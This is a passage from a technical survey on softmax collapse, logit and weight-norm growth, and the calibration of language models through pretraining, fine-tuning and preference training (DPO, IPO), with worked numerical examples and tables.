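| Standard, fp64 | 100.0% (17.9) | 100.0% (27.4) | 97.2% (30.1) |
| Exact formula, bf16 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.8% (27.4) | 98.9% (36.8) |
| Exact formula, fp32 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.6% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |

With the standard formula, the margins stay near or below the threshold for each number format, and with the exact formula they don't depend on the format. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the standard fp32 results varied by about five percentage points between runs and each average covers only three to five runs. On the harder task where a spike cut accuracy to 23%, the exact formula avoided the spike and accuracy rose to 85%.

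Maaz found that the first published code returned invalid gradients when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity, and supplied a fix. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the code and report that the version used in their experiments never had the error.

### Where the margin stops growing

With rounding out of the way, the margins in the table level off at values that depend on ε. Barron and colleagues derive this from AdamW's update rule. At each step, AdamW moves a weight θ by an amount proportional to the averaged gradient divided by its recent size plus ε, and also shrinks θ in proportion to the weight decay strength λ. If the weights have stopped moving, the averages equal the current gradient g and its size |g|, so

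g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0.

While |g| is much larger than ε, the first term has a size of about 1 however small the gradient becomes, so the margin keeps growing quickly. Once |g| falls below ε, the term shrinks in proportion to g, and weight decay catches up when |g| is about ελ|θ|. Because the gradient shrinks like exp(-m), taking logarithms gives

m ≈ log(1/ε),

plus smaller terms that depend on λ and the weights. For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the margin levels off near 18.4. The predictions for the other two columns are 27.6 and 36.8, close to the measured 27.4 and 36.8.

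In the one-weight example, an ordinary penalty on the weights with λ = 0.01 gave an optimal weight of 3.36 and left a probability of 3.4% on the wrong label. Under AdamW with the same λ and the usual ε, the equation above gives a weight of 19.8 and a wrong-label probability of about 2.5 in a billion. Reducing λ to 0.001 raises the weight only to 22.2, while increasing ε to 10⁻⁴ lowers it to 11.3. So ε, which engineers include to prevent division by zero, can affect confidence more than λ does.

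The approximation has a limit because the first term cannot exceed 1 in size, so no weight can settle above 1/λ. With λ = 1, the single weight would stop just below 1, far short of 18.4. Barron and colleagues' transformer could reach that margin with λ = 1 because many small weights contribute to each logit.

The default ε also helps explain why spikes are common in fp32. The equilibrium margin of 18.4 is slightly above the rounding threshold of 16.6, so the margin reaches the threshold before it can settle. With weight decay and an ε of 10⁻⁷ or more, the margin settles at 16.1 or below, and the spikes don't occur.

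Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient, and in Barron and colleagues' experiments the margin rose past log(1/ε) and kept rising. This agrees with Fan and Szepesvári's analysis of linear classifiers, in which growth under Adam is rapid up to about the same margin, then slows but never stops. Weight decay therefore bounds the logits in practice, but at a level too high for confidence to be moderate. If a network had a margin of about log(1/ε) in favour of a wrong answer, its loss on that example would be about 18.

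### StableMax

Prieto and colleagues also tried to avoid softmax collapse by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Their StableMax maps a logit x to x + 1 if x is zero or more and to 1/(1 - x) if x is negative, then divides these values by their sum as usual. For logits of 9, -9 and -9, the values are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.99999997 under softmax. With logits ten times as large, the wrong classes still get a combined probability of 0.02%.

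Networks trained with StableMax and no regularisation grokked on modular addition and two other tasks where ordinary cross-entropy had failed, and their weight norms increased substantially as they grokked. Grokking therefore doesn't require weight norms to fall, although researchers had often seen them fall during grokking and some had proposed that the fall was necessary.

StableMax still has no finite optimum, because its loss falls whenever a correctly classified example's logits grow. The loss falls so slowly that the logits have to become very large. In Barron and colleagues' comparison, margins reached between about 2,300 and 21,000, and test accuracy was between 95.6% and 97.4%, somewhat lower than with the exact formula.

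StableMax also lowers accuracy on larger tasks. Prieto and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 69.3% to 65.9%. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the share of words that were among the model's five most likely predictions fell from 60.5% to 51.9%. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model nevertheless both trained with StableMax for stability. That paper's own versions replace StableMax's straight line with polynomials closer to the exponential, to recover some of softmax's accuracy.

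### Removing the scaling direction

Prieto and colleagues' other method, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), acts on the gradient instead of the loss. It subtracts the part of the gradient that is parallel to the weights and uses only the rest. For weights w and gradient g, the remaining part is

g - (w·g / w·w) w.

If w is (3, 4) and g is (1, 2), for example, the parallel part is (1.32, 1.76) and the update uses (-0.32, 0.24). The update can turn the weight vector but can't simply stretch it. (The vector still lengthens very slightly, because a step at right angles to it always ends a little farther from the origin.)

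On the arithmetic tasks, ⊥Grad removed the delay that defines grokking. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This is good evidence that naïve loss minimisation causes the delay.

If stretching the weights also causes overconfidence, ⊥Grad should improve calibration. Hedges (2025) tested this in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, using CIFAR-10 with only 10% of the training images. Hedges trained a ResNet-18 twenty times and a larger WideResNet five times with each method, and also fitted a temperature to the ResNet-18 networks.

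| Network and measure | Ordinary gradient | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-18, average confidence | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18, ECE | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| ResNet-18, ECE after temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| WideResNet, accuracy | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| WideResNet, ECE | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The ResNet-18 networks became slightly less confident, but the difference in ECE was small enough to be due to chance. The difference for the WideResNet was statistically significant, though it is based on ten runs in total. Temperature scaling helped far more than ⊥Grad and left no difference between the two methods.

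The experiment also doesn't directly test unbounded norm growth. Hedges used weight decay in both conditions, and the final weight norms of the ResNet-18 networks were almost identical, at 79.69 and 79.72. Any effect ⊥Grad had on those networks therefore didn't come from a smaller weight norm. A run without weight decay would show more clearly how much overconfidence the scaling direction causes.

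### Robustness tests that depend on gradients

Softmax collapse can also make a finished network seem more robust than it is. A network is robust if small, irrelevant changes to an input don't alter its answer. Testers commonly use the gradient of the loss to search for one that does. If rounding has erased or distorted the gradient, the search can fail even though such a change exists, and testers then count the failure as robustness.

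In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported that networks suddenly become robust long after they fit their training data, and called this a kind of grokking. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the effect and found that it came mostly from weak tests and unstable training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and its apparent robustness jumped late in training. When they scaled down the logits before computing the loss to make the gradient usable again, practically no robustness remained. Computing in fp64 only delayed the false robustness, because this network's logits eventually grew too large for that format too.

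Small networks trained on handwritten digits remained somewhat robust under the stronger tests. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that those tests may have missed some weaknesses, or that the loss spikes mildly regularised the networks.

Testers can rescale the logits of a finished network in this way without retraining it. A large share of examples with a loss of exactly zero is a sign that they should. Ranking cases by probability has a related problem, because inputs with margins of 20 and 30 both get a probability of exactly 1 in fp32. An activation monitor's scores can saturate in the same way.

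### How far the arithmetic tasks represent large models

Modular addition is close to a worst case for logit growth. Every question has one right answer, the training set is small, and the network trains on all of it thousands of times. In ordinary text, the same words can have several continuations, so the loss has a finite optimum wherever the model can't distinguish the contexts. Barron and colleagues describe such extreme margins as uncommon in standard large-scale training.

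Liu and colleagues give two further reasons why such spikes are rare in practice. Weight decay limits the logits, and training on small batches makes it unlikely that all examples pass the rounding threshold at the same time. After a million steps on small batches, about half of the examples in one of their image classifiers had collapsed, but the rest kept Adam's averages large enough to prevent spikes.

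Softmax collapse does occur in language models. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 110 million parameters on web text, and about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were in fixed phrases such as "example.org", where the next token is almost certain. But computing the loss in fp64 didn't slow the growth of the model's logits. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 498 in fp64 and 183 in fp32, so logit divergence in language models must have another cause.

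Engineers who train in bf16 usually still compute the loss in fp32. Computing it at lower precision could make collapse more common, because many more tokens could reach the threshold. In bf16 the threshold is a margin of about 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 99.6%, and a language model can easily reach that on predictable text.

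## Language-model pretraining

Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy of a language model's next-token predictions over a large body of text. The same words can have several continuations, so the data may not be separable, and training may not drive the weights to grow without bound.

### Unique contexts and repeated ones

With unlimited text, each context would have a fixed distribution of next tokens. The logit differences that minimize cross-entropy would then be finite among tokens that can occur in that context, as with the disagreeing labels earlier.

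Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that long contexts almost never repeat in a real training set, so nearly every one has a single recorded continuation, just as each image in a classification dataset has a single label. A model with enough parameters to treat every context separately could fit all of them, and the training set would be separable for that model.

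Pretraining usually stays far from that point. A common budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the model has too few parameters to memorise more than a small share of the text. It also trains on most of the text only about once, so its updates come from text that is new to it. If the logits are too large for new text, the next updates reduce them. An image classifier in its 200th epoch gets no such correction. The main exceptions in pretraining are contexts whose continuation is practically certain, such as the fixed phrases mentioned earlier.

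### A linear model of next-token prediction

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses the case in which some contexts repeat with different continuations. The model has a fixed vector h for each distinct context, and its only trained parameters are an output matrix W with one row per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and h. The loss can't fall below the entropy of the next-token frequencies in the training data, which is the loss of a model that predicts those frequencies exactly. If some tokens never follow some context, no finite W reaches this bound, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

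The theorem needs two conditions:

- **Compatibility.** Some W makes the logit difference between any two tokens that follow a context equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.
- **Separability.** Some W gives all the tokens that follow a context the same logit, at least 1 above the logit of every token that never follows it.

Under these conditions, gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to its infimum and the norm of W to infinity. W splits into two orthogonal components. The first sets the logit differences among recorded continuations and stays finite, with those differences converging to the log-odds. The second separates recorded continuations from all other tokens. Its norm grows without bound, while its direction converges to that of the smallest-norm matrix that satisfies the separability condition. If every context has only one continuation,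 there is no finite component, and the result reduces to the ordinary max-margin result.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "Paris", "tea" and "coffee", and the training data contain two equally common contexts. "Paris" always follows "The capital of France is". After "She ordered a cup of", the next token is "tea" 75% of the time and "coffee" 25% of the time. If the context vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each context has its own column of W, and training on one doesn't affect the other. The table shows gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1.

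| Step | First context: logit gap, Paris over tea | First context: probability of Paris | Second context: logit gap, tea over coffee | Second context: probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.986 | 1.12 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.9999 | 1.10 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.2 | 0.999999 | 1.10 | 0.000001 |

The gap between "tea" and "coffee" converges to log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, while both gaps involving "Paris" keep growing like log t. The weight norm grows without bound, but the model's top probability in the second context converges to the correct 75%. The growth therefore makes this model certain about which tokens can't occur without making it overconfident in choosing among the rest.

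That certainty may be misplaced. If customers occasionally order cocoa but none did in the training data, the probability of "cocoa" falls toward zero, just like the probability of "Paris". Thrampoulidis notes that older language models avoided this with smoothing, which reserves some probability for continuations that never appeared in the training data.

Both conditions hold whenever the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Real models don't meet this requirement, because they have thousands of dimensions and vastly more contexts. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and nonlinear networks can meet the conditions with fewer dimensions. Still, the theorem describes a possible end state more than an ordinary pretraining run.

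It also holds the context vectors fixed, whereas a real network learns them. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial languages in which every context had exactly one continuation. In one language, each of 800 inputs combined a unique number with a shade and a shape, such as dark red and small circle. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle shares anything with a red square.

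After 30 epochs, the largest network represented inputs with a shared colour or shape as similar. By epoch 10,000 this structure had weakened, and the last layer had moved toward neural collapse, in which all labels are equally far apart. Earlier layers could retain some of the structure. A probe that relied on the similarity of red inputs in the last layer would have lost much of its signal, although the network still gave the right answers. A language model pretrained on text that appears about once may never reach that stage.

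### Norm growth in T5

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured the weight norm at 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers.

This is much faster than the growth in the linear theory. Between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000, √t rises tenfold, while log t rises by half. A random walk also moves away from its starting point like √t, so this pattern is no evidence that T5's training data were separable. (Merrill and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on the approximate homogeneity of transformers.)

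They also found that the cosine similarity between successive checkpoints approached 1, and took this as a sign that the direction of the weights was converging. A random walk would show much the same trend. If its steps are at right angles to one another and the 104 checkpoints are equally spaced, the last two have a cosine similarity of √(103/104), or about 0.995.

The growth can still affect what a network computes. Merrill and colleagues prove that if all the weights grow at the same rate, the network approaches a saturated version of itself, which is the limit as every weight is multiplied by an ever larger number. This matters most for attention, where a softmax sets how much each position in the text contributes. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give attention weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the first attention weight to 0.9999. In a saturated network, the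 highest-scoring position gets all the attention weight, and positions tied for the highest score share it equally.

One study measured saturation by multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 and comparing its internal representations before and after. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. It reached 1.00 in small transformers trained for the study. Most attention heads in these small models either focused on about one position or spread their attention evenly over all the available text.

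### Why longer weights need not raise the logits

Current transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. One common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13). If a weight matrix feeds directly into such a layer, making the matrix ten times as large doesn't change the layer's output.

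In a real transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, and normalisation acts on that total. Scaling all the blocks' outputs together has no effect, but scaling only one changes its share of the total. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) therefore treats practical transformers as only approximately scale-invariant.

Scale invariance removes the link between weight norm and confidence that exists in homogeneous networks, where scaling up the weights always enlarges the logits. It also causes weight growth in another way. If rescaling a matrix leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along the matrix. Every gradient step is then orthogonal to the matrix and slightly increases its norm, as with ⊥Grad.

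For such weights, the norm mainly affects how fast the model learns, because a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. In pretraining runs described in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the weights kept growing without weight decay, and each step turned them less. With weight decay, the loss was higher at first but lower in the end.

Attention scores depend on the product of two sets of activations, called queries and keys. Engineers can normalise these too, so that larger query and key weights no longer sharpen attention. The saturation found in T5 therefore needn't appear in newer models. The final logits depend on the output embeddings (the rows of the output matrix, one per token) and on the last normalisation layer, which usually has its own learned scaling factors.

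### The balance between growth and weight decay

With weight decay, the norm stops growing when the shrinkage offsets the growth. Suppose each step adds a piece of length ηc at right angles to a matrix W, where η is the step size and c is a constant. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm rises by η²c². Weight decay of strength λ lowers it by about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two effects cancel when

‖W‖ = c√(η/(2λ)).

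Quadrupling the weight decay therefore halves the equilibrium norm. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calculates that the norm approaches this equilibrium exponentially at a constant step size, but describes the calculation as inaccurate early in training, when gradients change quickly.

In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training data influence the equilibrium. They replaced the gradients with random numbers and ran Adam with the same step sizes and weight decay as in a real run. The norm of the simulated output matrix matched the real one throughout under strong weight decay, and was close to it under weak weight decay.

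They then varied η/λ for the output matrix while holding ηλ fixed, which changes the matrix's norm but not how fast it learns. When the model had no other way to adjust its logits, their size varied with the norm, and the loss was worse at both extremes. When the model could also learn a single multiplier for the logits, the multiplier offset the change in the norm, so the logits stayed about the same size and the loss barely changed.

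On separable data, a larger multiplier would always lower the training loss, but here the multiplier fell when the matrix was too large. This is good evidence that pretraining has a finite best logit scale, at least over runs of this length.

Weight norms also depend heavily on the training schedule in other pretraining runs. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing after about 120 to 180 billion tokens. The norm of the output embeddings peaked near 100 billion tokens and then fell, while a penalty called z-loss kept the logit scale flat. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with weight decay only early in the run. When the weight decay ended, the model's norms were 12% to 16% of those in a run without it. At the end of training, they were still only 60% to 66% as large.

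Gradient norms can be misleading in a similar way. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows a language model whose gradient norm more than doubled late in training, and traces the rise to the interaction of weight decay, normalisation layers and a changing step size.

### Output-logit divergence

The logits of a language model can still become very large, for a reason unrelated to separability. As in the small networks, exact gradients sum to zero across the classes, which here are the tokens in the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent keeps the average output embedding fixed. Adam does not, even without rounding errors, because it divides gradients by their recent sizes, which differ greatly between common and rare tokens. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) explain in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the average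 embedding then drifts away from zero, and the average logit drifts with it.

In exact arithmetic, this drift has no effect on confidence, because only the differences between logits matter. In bf16, rounding can change those differences, since neighbouring numbers just above 128 are a full unit apart. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and the others to 128. The token with the larger logit should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers the probability to 0.091.

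Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, link these errors to runs that appear stable for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varied the precision of the output layer. Models that kept the layer's weights in bf16 failed first, followed by those that stored the weights in fp32 but multiplied them in bf16, which is the usual practice. Models that used fp32 throughout the layer remained stable in all five repetitions, although their logits also grew.

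The drift probably explains why the average logit in Liu and colleagues' language model reached the hundreds even when they computed the loss in fp64. The drift differs from softmax collapse because the rounding errors arise in the logits, before the loss is computed. Chen and colleagues found that Barron and colleagues' exact formula delayed the failures but didn't prevent them. They provoked these failures in small models with unusually large step sizes, so the timing may differ in large ones.

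### Methods for controlling the logits

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared five ways to keep the logits small, training models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven step sizes between 0.0003 and 0.3. For each method, they averaged the gap between the final loss at each step size and the lowest final loss. A smaller average in the table means training was less sensitive to the step size. Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

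| Method | What it does | 16 million parameters | 57 million | 221 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.306 | 0.508 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | shrinks the output embeddings by 0.01% per step | 0.211 | 0.102 | 0.253 |
| z-loss | adds 10⁻⁴ (log Z)² to the loss | 0.054 | 0.235 | 0.109 |
| Logit soft-capping | replaces each logit l with 30 tanh(l/30) | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| μ-loss | adds 10⁻⁴ times the squared length of the average output embedding to the loss | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
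| μ-centring | subtracts the average output embedding from every output embedding after each step | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

The last three methods performed about equally well. The most widely used method, z-loss, came next, and weight decay helped least. Divergence depends partly on chance, so small differences in the table mean little.

Chen and colleagues add a sixth method, training the output layer by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and the rest of the model with AdamW. In their small models, this method, z-loss and μ-centring each prevented the late failures in all five repetitions. Using fp32 for the output layer also works but is slower and takes more memory.

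None of these methods is designed to correct confidence. In the example with eleven logits, log Z is about 130.5, so z-loss adds 1.7 to the loss. Subtracting 130.5 from every logit removes the penalty without changing any probability. A model can also keep the penalty near zero while giving the correct token a probability close to 1, by keeping that token's logit near 0 and pushing the others far below it. On separable data, cross-entropy with z-loss therefore still has no finite optimum.

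Soft-capping limits confidence because no two logits can differ by more than 60. With the 50,304-token vocabulary used in these experiments, that still allows a logit margin of up to about 49, far more than miscalibration requires. μ-centring does not change any probability. A monitor with a threshold on raw logits could therefore give false alarms as the average logit drifts, while one that uses probabilities would be unaffected until rounding errors set in.

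### Calibration of base models

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are mostly well calibrated, including in the meaning of their answers. This suggests that weight growth does not make base models overconfident as it does image classifiers.

In one study, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Models with 500 million parameters were about as well calibrated as models with 70 billion.

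Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model has an easy way to reduce its loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question, counting only whether the top answer is right. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

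The argument applies to the loss on new text, which pretraining on fresh data lowers directly. On a training set that the model fits perfectly, the same argument would imply that the loss is lowest at 100% confidence.

The model must also be able to estimate how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. It usually can't do this if it reasons step by step before answering. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematics problems were badly underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

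### Entropy in long generations

A model that is well calibrated on single answers may not stay calibrated over a long text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy on text it generates with its loss on human text, which should be equal in a calibrated model. In base models, the entropy per token rose above the loss and kept rising as the text got longer.

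During training, every context comes from human text, but during generation the model continues its own text, including its mistakes. An unlikely token can create a context unlike those seen in training, where the model's predictions become less certain and further mistakes more likely. This makes the model too uncertain, which is the opposite of the effect growing logits would have.

Increasing model size reduces calibration error only slightly on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues found that the error scales roughly as model size to the power -0.05 for text and -0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large has about 11% less error on text and 50% less on code. Sampling at a temperature below 1 lowers the entropy but raises the loss on human text, because the model gives too little probability to less common continuations.

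### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can restore the conditions that pretraining avoids. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters for several epochs on 10,000 questions, each with only one reference answer. The model has more than enough parameters to fit every answer. From the second epoch onward, it has seen every example before, so the training loss no longer estimates its loss on new questions. Calibration error rose, as expected, in the fine-tuning runs by Xie and colleagues described earlier.

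*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models over ten epochs of fine-tuning. A measure of how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones fell by as much as 0.29 between consecutive epochs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Adjusting a single temperature may not repair such a change in how confidence ranks outputs.

Studies of instruction tuning, which trains a model on example responses to requests, also find worse calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) report in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that calibration deteriorated significantly in various open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same in every language tested, including some unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Memorising particular answers can't easily explain overconfidence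 in those languages, but a general increase in the logit scale could.

Nakkiran and colleagues got a milder result with Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version that also went through preference training was much worse. Fine-tuning on examples still uses cross-entropy, which rewards correct probabilities as long as the model doesn't overfit. Differences in the number of epochs, and in whether calibration was measured on single tokens or whole answers, could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

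Overconfidence may also have causes other than the logit scale. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that they are significantly less confident in the same answer when it comes from the user. Rescaling the logits by a fixed factor can't correct this bias, because it depends on who gave the answer.

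A model's confidence can remain useful for ranking its solutions after further training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models on mathematics problems and found that those trained with reinforcement learning had the most reliable confidence for choosing among several completed solutions. Using that confidence, while accounting for where in the solution it was measured, improved accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over a majority vote.

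A base model can be used to correct overconfidence in the model post-trained from it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closer to the base model's, which requires no labelled answers. Including many questions on which the two models prefer different answers would make the post-trained model underconfident on the rest. When such a question has two options, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 50%. Raising the temperature lowers the post-trained model's confidence toward 50% but never below it, so the best match on that question is an infinite temperature.

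## Preference training and reward models

Preference training adjusts a language model to people's choices between pairs of responses. It usually follows instruction tuning, and in the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, it was the stage that left Mistral-7B much less well calibrated. Its standard losses are forms of logistic regression. Most preference datasets hold only one label per pair, so the score gap that best fits a pair's label is usually infinite.

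### Comparisons as logistic regression

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks a winner y_w over a loser y_l. A reward model is a network that learns from such choices to give each response a score r(x, y). It normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that people prefer one response is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores. The loss on one pair is then

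-log σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)).

If u is the score gap, this equals log(1 + exp(-u)), the logistic loss. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) therefore describe reward modelling as training a binary classifier.

Suppose the score is linear, so that r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) for some feature vector φ. The gap is then the dot product of w and the difference between the two feature vectors. Training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on these differences, with the label +1 for every pair. If some w ranks every pair correctly, the max-margin theorem applies, so gradient descent increases the norm of w without limit.

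### One label per pair

Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer response A to response B. If many of them label the pair, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets use one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. The recorded split is then 100/0, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Chen and colleagues distinguish this split from real unanimity, because one person's choice is a poor estimate of what everyone would choose.

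If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a single recorded choice will be B 40% of the time, and a reward model that fits that choice becomes certain of the less popular answer. Across many such pairs, the model's confidence in the recorded choices approaches 100%, although a second annotator would agree with only 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

A flexible enough model can fit every label if each response appears in only one pair. Comparisons among three or more responses can prevent this by forming a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores fits a cycle, and the loss on it is lowest when all three scores are equal. If the true order is A, B, C and each label has a 60% chance of matching it, labeling each pair once produces a cycle 24% of the time and separable labels the other 76%.

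Training for one epoch limits the problem, as it does in pretraining, because the model never sees the same label twice.

### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's scores guide the training of a language model, called the policy. The policy maximises its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference model. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and the reference is normally the language model before preference training. For a given prompt, the best policy is

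π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It solves this equation for r and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The unknown constant is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves

-log σ(τh), where h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) - log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)).

The log-ratio h measures how much more the policy favours the winner than the reference does. DPO is therefore logistic regression too, with τh as the score gap. (Many papers write β for τ.)

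When τ is small, even a mild preference changes the policy a lot. With τ = 0.1, the 60/40 preference gives h = 4.05, which multiplies the reference model's odds by 58. If the reference model produced A 70% of the time and B 30%, the trained policy produces A 99.3% of the time. The loss still implies the correct preference probability, σ(τh) = 60%. Preference training can therefore make a language model's answers overconfident even when the loss has a finite optimum and training reaches it.

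### Why the penalty loses its force

Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one of which everyone prefers. Fitting this preference with the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite gap between the two scores, so the optimal policy never produces the other response, whatever the weight τ on the KL penalty. The penalty can't prevent this because it is bounded. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50%, always producing the preferred one incurs a penalty of only τ log 2, while the gain in reward is infinite.

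The log-odds scale also exaggerates differences near certainty. Raising the share of people who prefer a response from 99% to 99.33% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Small samples can make preferences look deterministic when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer A and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three agree 52% of the time, and a single label has nothing to disagree with. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that when preferences in the data look deterministic, the policy that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model.

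Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses, A, B and C, and one label for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO produced A every time at every τ they tried. If a response never wins a comparison, DPO pushes its probability to zero. Language models have far more possible responses than there are labels, so such cases are common.

Real DPO runs stop well short of this limit. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, for five epochs on a dataset of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap τh widened throughout training on most training pairs, while the validation loss fell and then rose. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

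They explain this with a threshold. If the reference makes the loser e^10 times as likely as the winner, h must exceed 10 before the trained model makes the winner more likely. With τ = 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall to 0.31, or to 0.007 if the ratio is e^50. Much of the fall in the loss came instead from wider gaps on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Early stopping and weight decay thus provide much of the regularisation that the penalty should provide. Hu, He and Wipf prove that such constraints also break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a small experiment, the DPO and RLHF policies differed more as weight decay increased. RLHF is partly protected because engineers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite, as Azar and colleagues note.

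### A finite target

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards a response with the probability that people prefer it to a randomly drawn one. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The best policy satisfies

h = (difference between the two responses' win probabilities)/τ.

Suppose people always prefer A to B, and the randomly drawn response is equally likely to be either. A beats the drawn response with probability 3/4, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and B beats it with probability 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1.

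The training loss leads to the same number. Each comparison enters it twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(h - 1/τ)² + h²] = (h - 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, so the minimum is at h = 1/(2τ). If h exceeds this value, the loss rises and the next update lowers h. In the two-response example, with a reference that gives both responses equal probability, the policy produces A 99.3% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 62% when τ is 1.

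The table shows the log-ratio that minimises each loss for two responses and τ = 0.1.

| Labels for the pair | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Many, 60% for A | 4.1 | 1.0 |
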